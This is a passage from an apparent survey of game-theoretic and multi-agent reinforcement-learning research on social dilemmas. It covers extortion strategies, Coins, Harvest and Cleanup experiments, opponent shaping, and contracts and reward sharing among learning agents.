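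Experiments with people fit this account. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs, and extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the game was long enough and the participants knew their opponent was a computer. People who know they face a fixed program have little reason to hold out for better terms.

Some strategies give an extortioner a reason to become fairer. Suppose Column always cooperates after Row cooperates, but only 20% of the time after Row defects. If Row is an extortioner that cooperates with probability 5/7, Row gets −1.4 and Column gets −1.8. If Row switches to always cooperating after Column cooperates, both get −1. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) calls such strategies "unbending" and finds that they steer adaptive extortioners towards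 fairness. Until Row adapts, however, Column does worse than the −1.57 it could get by giving in, and if Row never adapts, Column never recovers that loss.

Extortion also does badly against itself. If both players use the strategy in the example, each cooperates less and less often until both always defect. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concludes that extortion cannot be the final outcome of evolution, because successful extortioners spread and then meet each other. Extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) adds that such strategies can be stable if they can recognise one another. In a model where neighbours compete on a grid, *Unbending strategies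 shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) finds that extortioners could not dominate when unbending players were present, whatever their extortion factor.

Two extortioners may do better if they keep learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to extort an opponent that adapted during play, then trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other into cooperating more.

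### Remedies for unfair contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues suggest capping transfers as a remedy, though they acknowledge that a cap may reduce welfare. When player 1 proposes in the original unequal game, played once, a cap of 2 on signing payments works well because it changes the payoffs from 17 and 6 to 12 and 11. But in the modified game, a cap even slightly below 2 rules out any contract that player 1 would sign. The designer therefore needs to know the players' fallback payoffs, and must also stop the proposer from taking its share by defecting.

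Choosing the proposer at random carries less risk to welfare. If a coin toss decides who proposes in the original game, the expected payoffs are 12 and 11, the same as under an equal split. Only one agent proposes each time, so the guarantee of maximum welfare still holds. Each play still ends in payoffs of either 17 and 6 or 7 and 16, which may seem unfair if the players meet only once. A coin toss also doesn't correct for unequal fallbacks, so the expected payoffs in the modified game are 14.5 and 8.5.

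Agents that meet repeatedly could take turns to propose, so that the advantage evens out. This works if each contract covers a separate game. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that if one contract affects the conditions for negotiating the next, a proposer can use its turn to improve its own position for when the other proposes. The outcome of turn-taking is also less predictable with more players. Binmore and colleagues give an example in which three players take turns to propose how to divide a fixed amount. If their common discount factor is at least one half, any division can be an equilibrium.

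An agent gains little from the right to propose if the other side can easily replace it. Suppose two identical agents compete for player 2's place, and the one left out gets 6. They will keep improving their offers until player 1 gets 17, even though player 1 never makes an offer. Mohseni proves a similar result for groups that can supply the same input, and suggests that the groups can keep their leverage by controlling the input jointly.

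The default division that Geffner and colleagues propose could be either an equal split of the surplus or shares proportional to what each player would get without an agreement. The proportional rule would give player 1 about 12.4 in the original game and 15.3 in the modified one, so a strong fallback helps a player even more under this rule than under an equal split.

A guaranteed fallback helps the weaker player directly. Suppose an outsider promises to top up player 2's payoff to 9 if the talks fail. If player 1 proposes, it must now leave player 2 with 9 and can keep only 14. The outsider pays nothing, because the players sign. Player 1 also has no reason to spend resources on worsening player 2's fallback, because the outsider would make up the difference. But if the guarantee exceeds 16, no contract can satisfy both players. At 17, for instance, the talks fail, the players get only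 13 between them from the game, and the outsider has to pay player 2 11.

When the players alternate offers, the effect of the guarantee depends on how player 2 collects it. If player 2 gets 9 per round for as long as the talks continue, its payoff under an equal split of the surplus rises from 11 to 12.5. If it can collect 9 only by leaving the talks for good, the guarantee changes nothing, because player 2 would not give up 11 to get 9. Binmore and colleagues show that an option to leave matters only when it is worth more than the player would get by bargaining, and that the player then gets the value of that option. A guarantee of 12 for leaving would therefore raise player 2's payoff from 11 to 12.

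Mohseni argues that laws could protect a weaker party even after it has lost its leverage, but only if they still bind the stronger party. The outcome then depends on who enforces the laws and what that enforcer wants.

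## Experiments: reinforcement-learning agents without contracts

### Measuring a dilemma

A matrix game lists its payoffs in a table, but researchers have to measure them in games where agents move around a map, gather food and fight. Leibo and colleagues, who introduced sequential social dilemmas, did this by training agents under different conditions to obtain cooperators and defectors, then pairing these agents with one another.

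In Leibo and colleagues' first game, Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Firing earns no reward, so its only use is to get the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and much less when apples were plentiful. Leibo and colleagues took their cooperators from the plentiful settings and their defectors from the scarce ones. Where the pairings formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, with both greed and fear. Greed is the incentive to remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples. Fear is the incentive to avoid being the peaceful agent facing an aggressive one, who never gets time alone with the apples. Two aggressive agents each get some, because they take turns removing each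 other.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a single prey. Each wolf close enough to the prey when it is caught gets a reward, which is larger if both are close enough. Hunting alone counts as defecting. Depending on the settings, the measured payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, a game of Chicken or a Stag Hunt.

What agents learn depends on more than the payoffs. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than eating apples, but more cooperative in Wolfpack, where hunting together is the harder skill. More patient agents, those with higher discount factors, defected more in both games, although patience helps to sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a defector loses later rewards. In Gathering, an attack takes time now and brings extra apples later, so a patient agent has more reason to attack.

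For games with more than two agents, researchers use a Schelling diagram, which plots the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors against the number of other agents that cooperate. The game has fear if defectors get a higher payoff than cooperators when few others cooperate, and greed if they get a higher payoff when many do.

### Coins, Harvest and Cleanup

Three games are now standard tests. The rules below come from *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a fast software suite of such games.

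In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Taking a coin of the other agent's colour has the same effect as defecting in the background game. If both agents ignore colour, half the coins they take are the wrong colour, and each agent's gains and losses cancel out.

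In Harvest, agents eat apples worth 1 each, which grow in patches. At each step, an eaten apple grows back with probability 0.025 if at least three other apples are nearby, 0.005 if there are two and 0.001 if there is one, so the average waits are 40, 200 and 1,000 steps. With no apples nearby, it never grows back, so an agent that eats the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for everybody. Agents can also zap one another with a beam that temporarily removes the target.

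Cleanup, introduced in the background section, has seven agents and requires work instead of restraint. Clearing the polluted river makes apples grow but earns the agent nothing. After the first 50 steps, pollution builds up at a constant rate. Apples grow more slowly as it spreads and stop growing once it passes a threshold.

Guo and colleagues trained independent learners on these games with a standard policy-gradient method. They also trained agents that value a reward to another agent at a fraction $\rho$ of the same reward to themselves. At $\rho = 1$, all agents share a common reward. The mean returns were:

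| Game | Own reward only | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, two closed rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

Agents that learned from their own reward alone did badly everywhere, as the gradient argument would suggest. In Coins, they collected about 101 coins of their own colour and, judging by their return of 39, about 62 of the other colour. In Harvest, they left fewer than two apples on the map on average, while agents with a common reward left 17 or more. In Cleanup, they earned nothing. Guo and colleagues found that apples grow in Cleanup only if at least three agents clean, so an agent that starts cleaning alone gains nothing. Sharing one neural network among the agents made almost no difference to learning,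 although Bertrand and colleagues' proof about cooperation depends on a shared table.

The results for Coins match a simple calculation. An agent that takes the other's coin gains 1 and counts the other's loss as $2\rho$, so taking the coin is worth $1 - 2\rho$ to it. This value falls to zero at $\rho = 0.5$, where the return reaches its maximum, to within 2.

Agents trained to maximise welfare may not achieve the highest welfare. In Cleanup, the return under a common reward was little more than half the return at $\rho = 0.5$. Guo and colleagues suggest that with a common reward, an agent has trouble telling which of its actions produced the reward, and can benefit from the others' work while doing none.

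### How labels and maps affect the result

Guo and colleagues drew their Schelling diagrams using agents trained on a common reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own reward as defectors. In these diagrams, Cleanup involves greed, while Coins and Harvest involve only fear. Coins and Harvest therefore resemble a Stag Hunt, in which an agent surrounded by cooperators does better by cooperating too. This is odd for Coins, because taking the other's coin always earns 1 and Guo and colleagues list the game as a prisoner's dilemma.

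Demir and colleagues instead created cooperators by blocking some of their actions. In Coins, cooperators could not pick up the other agent's coins. In Harvest, they could not zap or eat apples from sparse areas. Defectors earned more than cooperators in both games, even when the others cooperated. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Guo and colleagues' defectors had learned among other defectors, so they had no chance to learn to exploit cooperators. The two teams also used different versions of the games, and the agents in Demir and colleagues' versions were unequal.

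The difference matters for the choice of remedy, because reassurance can be enough in a Stag Hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. The map also matters, since a single defector severely reduced everyone else's returns on the open Harvest map, but it took more than one on the map with two closed rooms. These experiments test learning methods in games designed to contain a dilemma, so they cannot show how often agents outside the laboratory will face one, or which kind.

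### Agents with unequal rewards or abilities

Demir and colleagues built four unequal versions of Coins and Harvest. They trained independent deep Q-learning agents on each for 5 million steps, in ten separate runs. Harvest had ten agents, five of each type.

| Version | Difference between the agents | What independent learners did |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, rewards | One earns 1.5 per coin, the other 0.5 | Took both colours; average return fell to zero |
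| Harvest, rewards | Five earn 1.5 per apple, five earn 0.5 | Defected; low-reward agents zapped more |
| Coins, spawning | After one agent takes the other's coin, only its own colour appears for 25 steps | Both acted selfishly; the agent with this ability earned less |
| Harvest, beam | Five have a wider zapping beam | Defected; wide-beam agents zapped more effectively |

The spawning ability backfired because the other agent collected mostly the thief's coins for a while after each theft, and each one it took reduced the thief's reward by 2.

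In the unequal-reward version of Coins, Demir and colleagues scaled the penalties as well as the rewards. The high-reward agent gains 1.5 for each coin it takes and loses 3 when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. For the low-reward agent, these figures are 0.5 and 1. If the high-reward agent takes a coin of the other's colour, total welfare rises by 0.5 (1.5 − 1), just as it would if the low-reward agent had taken it, so only the division of welfare changes. But if the low-reward agent takes a coin of the high-reward agent's colour, total welfare falls by 2.5 (0.5 − 3) instead of rising by 1.5.

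These unequal rewards only scale each agent's payoffs in the standard game by a constant, which does not change its incentives, so the low-reward agents in Harvest had no more reason to zap than the high-reward agents did. Their greater aggression must come from the learning process, perhaps because deep Q-learning is sensitive to the size of rewards.

Demir and colleagues then tested two existing methods that reward agents for equality. The first, inequity aversion, replaces agent $i$'s reward $r_i$ with

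$$r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_j - e_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_i - e_j,\, 0)$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $e_i$ is a running total of agent $i$'s recent rewards, in which older rewards count for less. The first penalty applies when the agent is behind others, and the second when it is ahead. The other method, social value orientation, penalises an agent when the ratio between its own recent rewards and the others' average differs from a target, which in these experiments was equality.

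Both methods assume that an agent earning more is behaving worse. When rewards are unequal by design, the methods penalise agents even if they all behave identically. In Harvest, Demir and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3 and $\beta$ to 0.05. If every agent eats one apple every ten steps, a low-reward agent earns 0.05 per step from apples but is penalised at least 1.5 per step for earning less than others.

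Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents ate the apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty. The formula alone doesn't explain it, because the low-reward agents would have narrowed the gap by eating more. The penalty depends largely on what the other agents eat, so it may have masked the effect of an agent's own actions.

Under social value orientation, low-reward and high-reward agents zapped equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game, which means that the low-reward agents were targeting them. A zapped agent can't eat, so these attacks reduced the inequality that the method penalised.

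The main remedy was to rescale each agent's recent rewards before comparing them, so that 0 was the lowest value that agent had experienced and 1 the highest. Demir and colleagues illustrate this with the payoffs from the background section, but add five years to one prisoner's sentence in every outcome. Mutual cooperation then yields −1 and −6, which looks very unequal. After rescaling, both payoffs are 0.67, because each is two thirds of the way from that prisoner's worst outcome to its best.

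With inequity aversion modified in this way, both agents in the unequal-reward version of Coins learned to collect only their own coins. Under the modified social value orientation, low-reward agents in Harvest no longer singled out richer ones. The change works well here partly because it reverses the scaling that created the inequality. It does not make earnings more equal, since a high-reward agent still gets three times as much per apple.

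The modified methods included two more changes. Demir and colleagues gave agents with an advantage a stronger social motive, setting the weights by hand. In Harvest with inequity aversion, for example, the weight was 6 for high-reward and wide-beam agents and 4 for the rest. Agents also estimated one another's success from those they could see, instead of having access to everyone's rewards. With all three changes, wide-beam and standard agents in Harvest behaved more alike, whereas ordinary inequity aversion had widened the gap between them. The changes were tested together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. Estimating success from visible agents cannot have mattered in Coins, where each agent sees the whole map.

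### Power and reciprocity

Other kinds of inequality do change incentives. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) defines power as the ability to give a partner a larger benefit. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs either player $c$. A high-power player's cooperation gives the other $(1+a)b$, while a low-power player's gives $(1-a)b$, where $a$ measures the inequality. The total benefit from mutual cooperation is always $2b$, but the high-power player gets the smaller share.

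Suppose the low-power player uses tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. If $\gamma$ is the probability of another round, the high-power player gets $(1-a)b - c$ in every round by cooperating, or $(1-a)b$ once by defecting. Cooperation is therefore stable only if

$$\frac{(1-a)b - c}{1-\gamma} > (1-a)b, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \gamma > \frac{c}{(1-a)b}$$

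With the background payoffs ($c = 1$, $b = 2$), the threshold between equals is 0.5, as before. It rises to 0.63 when $a$ is 0.2 and to 0.83 when $a$ is 0.4. When $a$ is 0.5 or more, no amount of repetition is enough.

Colnaghi and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Each player was equally likely to have high or low power in any encounter, and could play tit-for-tat or always defect depending on who was stronger. Average cooperation fell as inequality rose, and fell faster when repeated meetings were more likely. Strategies that took power into account rarely did best in the prisoner's dilemma. In populations of 500, with a cost of 0.4, a benefit of 1 and $a = 0.5$, defecting against everyone prevailed when repetition was unlikely and tit-for-tat against everyone when it was likely. In the Snowdrift game, also called Chicken, the best strategy when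 repetition was less likely was to play tit-for-tat with equals and stronger players but always defect against weaker ones.

Much of the result arises because the players in this model cannot pay each other. With the background payoffs and $a = 0.5$, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gains the high-power player nothing and the low-power player 2. If the low-power player could pay the other 1 per round for cooperating, both would gain. The model therefore shows that inequality weakens reciprocity when players cannot share the gains.

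### Agents that shape each other's learning

Agents can also differ in how they learn. Foerster and colleagues, whose independent learners almost always defected, designed an algorithm called LOLA that takes the other agent's learning into account. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two agents' policy parameters, an independent learner tries to raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. A LOLA agent tries to raise

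$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad\text{where}\qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

Here $\Delta\theta_2$ is the learning step that the LOLA agent expects the other agent to take next, and $\eta$ is the other agent's learning rate. This step depends on $\theta_1$, so the LOLA agent can choose its policy partly to influence what the other agent learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, such influence is possible only when the game is repeated (see the section on independent learners). *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that two LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat, each copying the other's last move with high probability.

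LOLA requires the other agent's parameters or an estimate of them. It also treats the other agent as an independent learner, so two LOLA agents model each other incorrectly. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", since each expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) removed the need to know the other agent's learning rule. It treats each full episode as one move in a larger game, where the shaping agent's move is to choose its next policy. Over many episodes, the shaping agent learns by trial and error how the other responds.

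What a shaper learns depends heavily on its training partner. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) found that model-free shapers usually exploit independent learners when trained against them, while two shapers trained against each other learn to reciprocate. The exploitation can take the form of the extortion described in the previous section, which a second shaper resists.

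Weis and colleagues found that training with varied partners can lead agents to cooperate without any special shaping algorithm. Their agents played half of their training games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, and had to work out from the play which kind of opponent they faced. The learners ended up cooperating with one another. When the researchers told the agents who their opponent was, or removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended up in mutual defection. The explanation is that varied opponents teach an agent to adapt during a game, which exposes it to extortion. This creates the mutual pressure to cooperate described in the previous section.

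In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a single learned rule, DUOS, to produce agents that exploited independent learners but cooperated with each other. The rule changes an agent's policy after each match, using only that agent's own payoffs and experience. By the end of a 50-match series of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an independent learner cooperated with the DUOS agent in 92.9% of rounds, while the DUOS agent cooperated in only 16.4%. When the researchers replayed each series with the DUOS agent using its final policy from the first match, the independent learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The exploitation therefore depended on how the DUOS agent's policy changed during the series, not only on its final policy. Two DUOS agents cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds.

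That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. When the rule played against itself during training, Lee and colleagues credited both agents with the average of their two payoffs. This shared reward removed the dilemma, so training directly rewarded the rule for cooperating with copies of itself. Weis and colleagues' result is better evidence that self-interested agents can reach cooperation in this way, because each of their agents learned from its own reward.

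Lee and colleagues also held tournaments between learning methods. DUOS had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma, although it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. Model-free shapers trained against independent learners had almost the lowest self-play score of any method, but a version trained against other shapers scored slightly higher in self-play than DUOS did. In Chicken, two kinds of shaper that had trained only against independent learners did not swerve. DUOS did not swerve against them either, so they mostly crashed. Skill at exploiting simpler learners can therefore reduce welfare when two skilled agents meet.

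Most of this evidence comes from two-player matrix games. In a version of Coins, DUOS did not learn to shape its opponent and behaved like an ordinary learner, probably because the form of the rule used there could only rescale a standard learning step. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a method that can handle more than two agents and more complex environments. It makes an agent favour actions that benefit another agent if it has done better than expected in their past interactions, and avoid such actions if it has done worse. Lee and colleagues left this method out of their tournaments because it did not pass their reproduction tests.

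## Experiments: reinforcement-learning agents with contracts

### One number to negotiate

When the agents in the previous section learned only from their own rewards, they earned nothing in Cleanup and ate almost everything in Harvest. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* tests whether adding a contract stage before play changes this. Christoffersen and colleagues used five games, with groups of two, four and eight agents, and ran each setting five times. In two of the games, each agent makes a single move. The other three last many steps and simulate a shared resource, pollution and traffic.

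The researchers wrote the terms of each contract in advance and left one number open, the size of the payment:

| Game | Selfish behaviour | Payment under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting | A defector pays the others |
| Public goods | Contributing little or nothing | An agent pays the others more, the less it contributes |
| Harvest | Eating apples where few are left | An agent pays the others for each such apple |
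| Cleanup | Leaving the river to others | The others pay an agent for each piece of waste it clears |
| Emergency Merge | Staying ahead of an ambulance | The ambulance pays cars that let it pass |

In Cleanup, the payment can be from 0 to 0.2 per piece of waste cleared. If an apple is worth 1, an agent paid the maximum must clear five pieces to earn as much as it gets from eating one apple.

The proof that contracts maximise welfare uses a penalty to control behaviour and a separate signing payment to divide the gains. In these experiments, each contract uses a single number for both. An agent that expects to eat apples wants the lowest payment that still gets the river cleaned, while an agent that expects to clean wants the highest. The theorem also doesn't cover contract spaces this small, so it was unclear how much they would help.

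Christoffersen and colleagues compared their own training method with four others:

- Joint training: one learner controls all the agents and maximises welfare.
- Separate training: the agents are independent learners and have no contracts.
- Gifting: independent learners can give reward away during play.
- Plain contracting: independent learners learn to propose, accept and play all at the same time.

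Joint training removes the dilemma, but it is an imperfect benchmark. If eight agents have five actions each, the single learner must choose among 390,625 combinations of actions at every step, so it may miss the best one.

### Why plain contracting falls short

Plain contracting did poorly in Cleanup with four and eight agents. The contract stage gives the agents more to explore, and signing can appear to bring no benefit, as a calculation for the prisoner's dilemma shows. Two untrained agents acting at random each average −1.5 without a contract. They also average −1.5 under a contract that makes defectors pay 1.5, because the payments cancel out on average. If both have already learned to defect, each gets −2 with or without the contract.

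Signing a contract becomes worthwhile only after the agents have learned to act differently under it, and they can learn this only in games where they have signed. Agents that learn to refuse contracts therefore stop getting the experience that would teach them to accept.

Larger groups make this worse, because everyone has to agree. If each agent accepts a proposal half the time at first, a group of two signs half of its proposals, a group of four signs one in eight, and a group of eight signs one in 128. Cleanup may add another difficulty. In Guo and colleagues' seven-agent version, apples grew only if at least three agents cleaned, so a signed contract would have produced no apples until several agents had responded to it.

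### Training in two phases

Christoffersen and colleagues' solution is Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, or MOCA, which separates learning to play from learning to negotiate:

1. The training program picks a contract at random for each game and imposes it on the agents. They learn how to play under whatever contract is in force.
2. The program then freezes the way the agents play. They learn which contract to propose and which to accept, using the rewards that the frozen policies earn.

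Suppose a contract in the prisoner's dilemma can require a defector to pay anything from 0 to 2. In the first phase, the agents learn to defect when the payment is below 1 and to cooperate when it is above 1. In the second phase, the proposer learns that payments above 1 give it a payoff of −1 and payments below 1 give it −2, and the other agent learns the same when deciding whether to accept. Because of the first phase, neither has to guess how they would behave under an untried contract.

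MOCA's name refers to multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act well under many different reward functions. Like the reasoning behind a subgame-perfect equilibrium, MOCA solves the last stage of a game before the earlier stages.

MOCA generally achieved higher welfare than separate training, gifting and plain contracting, except in Harvest with two agents and in the public-goods game. Two agents put less pressure on the apples than eight do, which may leave a contract with less to improve. The paper reports most results as bar charts with few exact figures, so the size of the gains is hard to determine. The length of training in the three longer games is also unclear, because the text gives 10 million steps and a figure caption gives 5 million.

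MOCA's success is weaker evidence about agents trained without a coordinator, because in its first phase someone makes all the agents practise under contracts that none of them has accepted. Independent firms or users training their own agents would have to agree to do this together. Plain contracting is closer to their situation, but it struggled in larger groups.

The first phase also gets harder as contracts become more detailed. Ten evenly spaced values cover the range of a single payment fairly well, but a contract with five numbers to set would need 100,000 combinations for the same coverage. Haupt and colleagues identified this exploration problem. In his thesis, Christoffersen lists larger problems with more agents as future work.

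### An ambulance behind a line of cars

Emergency Merge, the driving game from the section on power, tests contracts between unequal agents. Each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and a car's by 1. Suppose letting the ambulance pass would delay one car by three steps and save the ambulance three. The car would lose 3 and the ambulance would gain 300, so welfare would rise by 297. A car that learns only from its own reward has no reason to let the ambulance pass.

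The car would also refuse to sign a contract that only fined it for blocking the ambulance, so the ambulance must pay it to give way. Any payment between 3 and 300 leaves both better off. Contracts helped in this game too, but because welfare is the same for every payment in that range, the result doesn't show how the cars and the ambulance shared the gain.

### Rewards that agents learn to give

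In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let agents reward one another without a contract. They argued that just adding a "give reward" action would not work well. Reinforcement learning evaluates an action by what follows in the same episode, but a gift may change the recipient's behaviour only after many episodes of learning, too late for the algorithm to credit the gift with the giver's gain.

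Their agents, called LIO, therefore learn a separate incentive function, which sets how much to give another agent depending on what it does. Each update has four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, including the rewards they give one another.
2. The recipients update their policies.
3. The agents play again with the new policies.
4. Each giver changes its incentive function according to how the recipients' learning affected its own reward from the game.

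In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose an agent gives the other a reward of $\eta_C$ for cooperating and $\eta_D$ for defecting. Cooperating lowers the other agent's own payoff by 1, so it learns to cooperate when $\eta_C - \eta_D$ is greater than 1. The giver gains 2 when the other cooperates, so a reward can benefit both. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation.

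They also devised a game called Escape Room, in which an agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door that opens only if enough others pull a lever. An agent loses 1 for moving to the lever, and independent learners never got a positive reward. LIO agents consistently found the best outcome, and in Cleanup they often found a nearly optimal division of labour.

Unlike a contract, LIO lets a giver change its incentive function at any update, so the recipient has no guarantee of future payment. It also requires the giver to know how the recipient learns, or to model this from the recipient's observations, actions and rewards. A contract takes every payment directly from another agent's reward. In LIO, the recipient's policy learns from the payment, but the payment is not deducted from the reward that trains the giver's policy. Instead, a separate cost term discourages the incentive function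 from giving too much.

### Shares in another agent's reward

Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, instead let agents trade shares of their future rewards with each other, an idea taken from the stock market. In the prisoner's dilemma, if each agent holds half of its own reward and half of the other's, the payoffs are exactly those under the contract with a payment of 1.5.

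If an agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and holds $1-s$ of the other's, cooperating changes its payoff by

$$-s + 2(1-s) = 2 - 3s$$

It therefore gains by cooperating when it keeps less than two thirds of its own reward. Kölle and colleagues tested several ways for two agents to reach such an arrangement:

| Rule | Combined reward per round after training |
|---|---|
| No sharing | −4 |
| Compulsory equal split | −2 |
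| Each agent decides every round whether to share; rewards are split only if both agree | −4 |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 50% | −2 |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 10% | −2 |

Optional sharing failed because an agent could withdraw at the moment it defected. If the other agent cooperates and offers to share, an agent gets −1 by cooperating and sharing, but 0 by defecting and keeping its reward. A trade of shares, however, lasts until both agents agree to reverse it, so an agent cannot escape the effect of its next defection. Agents chose whether to trade, but once made, a trade worked much like an enforced contract.

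The agents took a long time to learn to trade, and when they traded rewards in 50% blocks, they first learned to defect. With 10% blocks, each ended up with about 40% of its own rewards and 60% of the other's, well past the point where cooperating becomes better for each agent than defecting. Kölle and colleagues also found that sharing rewards could lead agents in Cleanup to divide the work between them.

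Money can play a similar role when agents take turns helping each other. In *History Matters* (2026), two independent Q-learning agents take turns deciding whether to give up a small reward so that the other gets a large one. Without payments, they never help. In a second version, each agent starts with one unit of money, and accepting a payment commits an agent to helping. After 5,000 episodes, each agent pays one unit when it is the other's turn to help, and gets help in return. The same money can pass back and forth, so the agents need only a small balance to sustain full cooperation.

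### When agents can break an agreement

Christoffersen and colleagues' agents cannot break a contract, but the agents in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) can. Four identical agents represent countries from 2016 to 2085. Each year, they make offers to one another, accept or reject them, and then choose their climate policies. In each offer, an agent promises to cut methane and asks another agent to cut methane too. An agent that does less than it agreed loses a fixed amount.

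The incentive to free-ride is small but real. When all four make equal efforts under medium climate damage, each gets −21.78. If one does less, its own reward rises to −21.69, while each of the others falls to −21.87. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues trained the agents three times at each level of penalty:

| Penalty | Collective reward, before penalties | Commitments broken | Highest average commitment by any agent | Peak warming (°C) |
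|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | – | – | 1.539 to 1.560 |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 5 to 15 of 69 | 0.68 | 1.470 to 1.483 |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | none | 0.83 | 1.467 to 1.473 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | none | 0.32 | 1.467 to 1.476 |

Commitments range from 0 to 1. Agreements without penalties did little to prevent free-riding. A low penalty raised the collective reward above the −87.12 that equal effort achieves, although agents still broke some commitments. A high penalty stopped the breaches, but agents then avoided large commitments and sometimes accepted no proposals.

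This last result seems to contradict the theory, in which a larger penalty does no harm because nobody has to pay it. Exploration may explain the difference. An agent that is still learning sometimes breaks a commitment by accident, so it can learn from a heavy penalty not to make commitments. It also matters that the money disappears instead of going to the other agents. If two identical agents each defect by mistake 5% of the time under a contract with a payment of 10, each pays an average of 0.5 per round, which it gets back on average if the payments go to the other agent but loses if they are destroyed.

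Peak temperatures were almost the same at the high and medium penalties, so more warming alone does not explain the loss at the high penalty. The agents evidently still cut emissions without committing to do so, but at least one run combined mitigation and protective investment less efficiently. With only three runs per setting, it is hard to tell how often that would happen. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and leave out the inequalities between countries that dominate real negotiations.

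### Searching for better terms, and who benefits

In newer work, an outside party called the principal designs the contract and searches for good terms. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a version of Cleanup where agents see only part of the state. The game starts with five harvesters. The principal chooses how many cleaners to recruit, up to five, and what share of the harvesters' rewards to pass on to them.

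Testing each contract means training all the agents again, which takes a lot of computation. The principal therefore builds a statistical model from the contracts tested so far and uses it to choose the next one. Each search was limited to 20 tests, and the first ten provided the model's starting data. Each recruited cleaner's expected return had to be at least 0, and the harvesters had to do at least as well as before.

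The best contract recruited all five cleaners and taxed the harvesters at 4%. Harvesters then earned 49.96, compared with 30.27 when nobody was recruited, while cleaners earned 0.28. If these are averages per agent, the cleaners got about 1.4% of the combined gain, even though their work made it possible. The principal aimed for a high total and only had to avoid leaving cleaners worse off, so nothing in its objective favoured a more equal split. This resembles the theoretical result that agents that can only accept or refuse get little more than their fallback payoff.

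Such figures are rare, because most of these experiments report welfare alone. In the thesis *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) studies agents that can send one another rewards and warns that agents can be exploited through their cooperation. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025), a principal offers the same contract to agents of different types and tries to make their outcomes fairer while maintaining welfare. Unlike in MOCA, the principal and the agents learn at the same time.

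The division depends partly on terms that the agents did not choose. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* points out that in earlier reinforcement-learning work, agents bargain only over a parameter of a fixed contract. In Cleanup, for example, the researchers had worked out that the contract should reward cleaning. Agents facing an unfamiliar dilemma would have to discover for themselves what to reward.

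Fully general contract terms are difficult to write. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* notes that a contract over joint actions may require an agent to specify what it would agree to for every combination of actions in every state. Sharing rewards avoids this because an enforcer needs to know only what each agent earned. But a fixed share cannot give a larger reward for cleaning when the river is dirty than when it is clean.

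Agents can also write contract terms in natural language. In Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues' *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (2023), agents driven by a language model negotiated contracts in the video game Minecraft, and a judge decided how the terms applied. In a version of Cleanup with mushrooms instead of apples, the agents reached two contracts and did better under either one than without a contract. The better contract gave each agent a permanent role, while the other made them switch tasks regularly, which took time.

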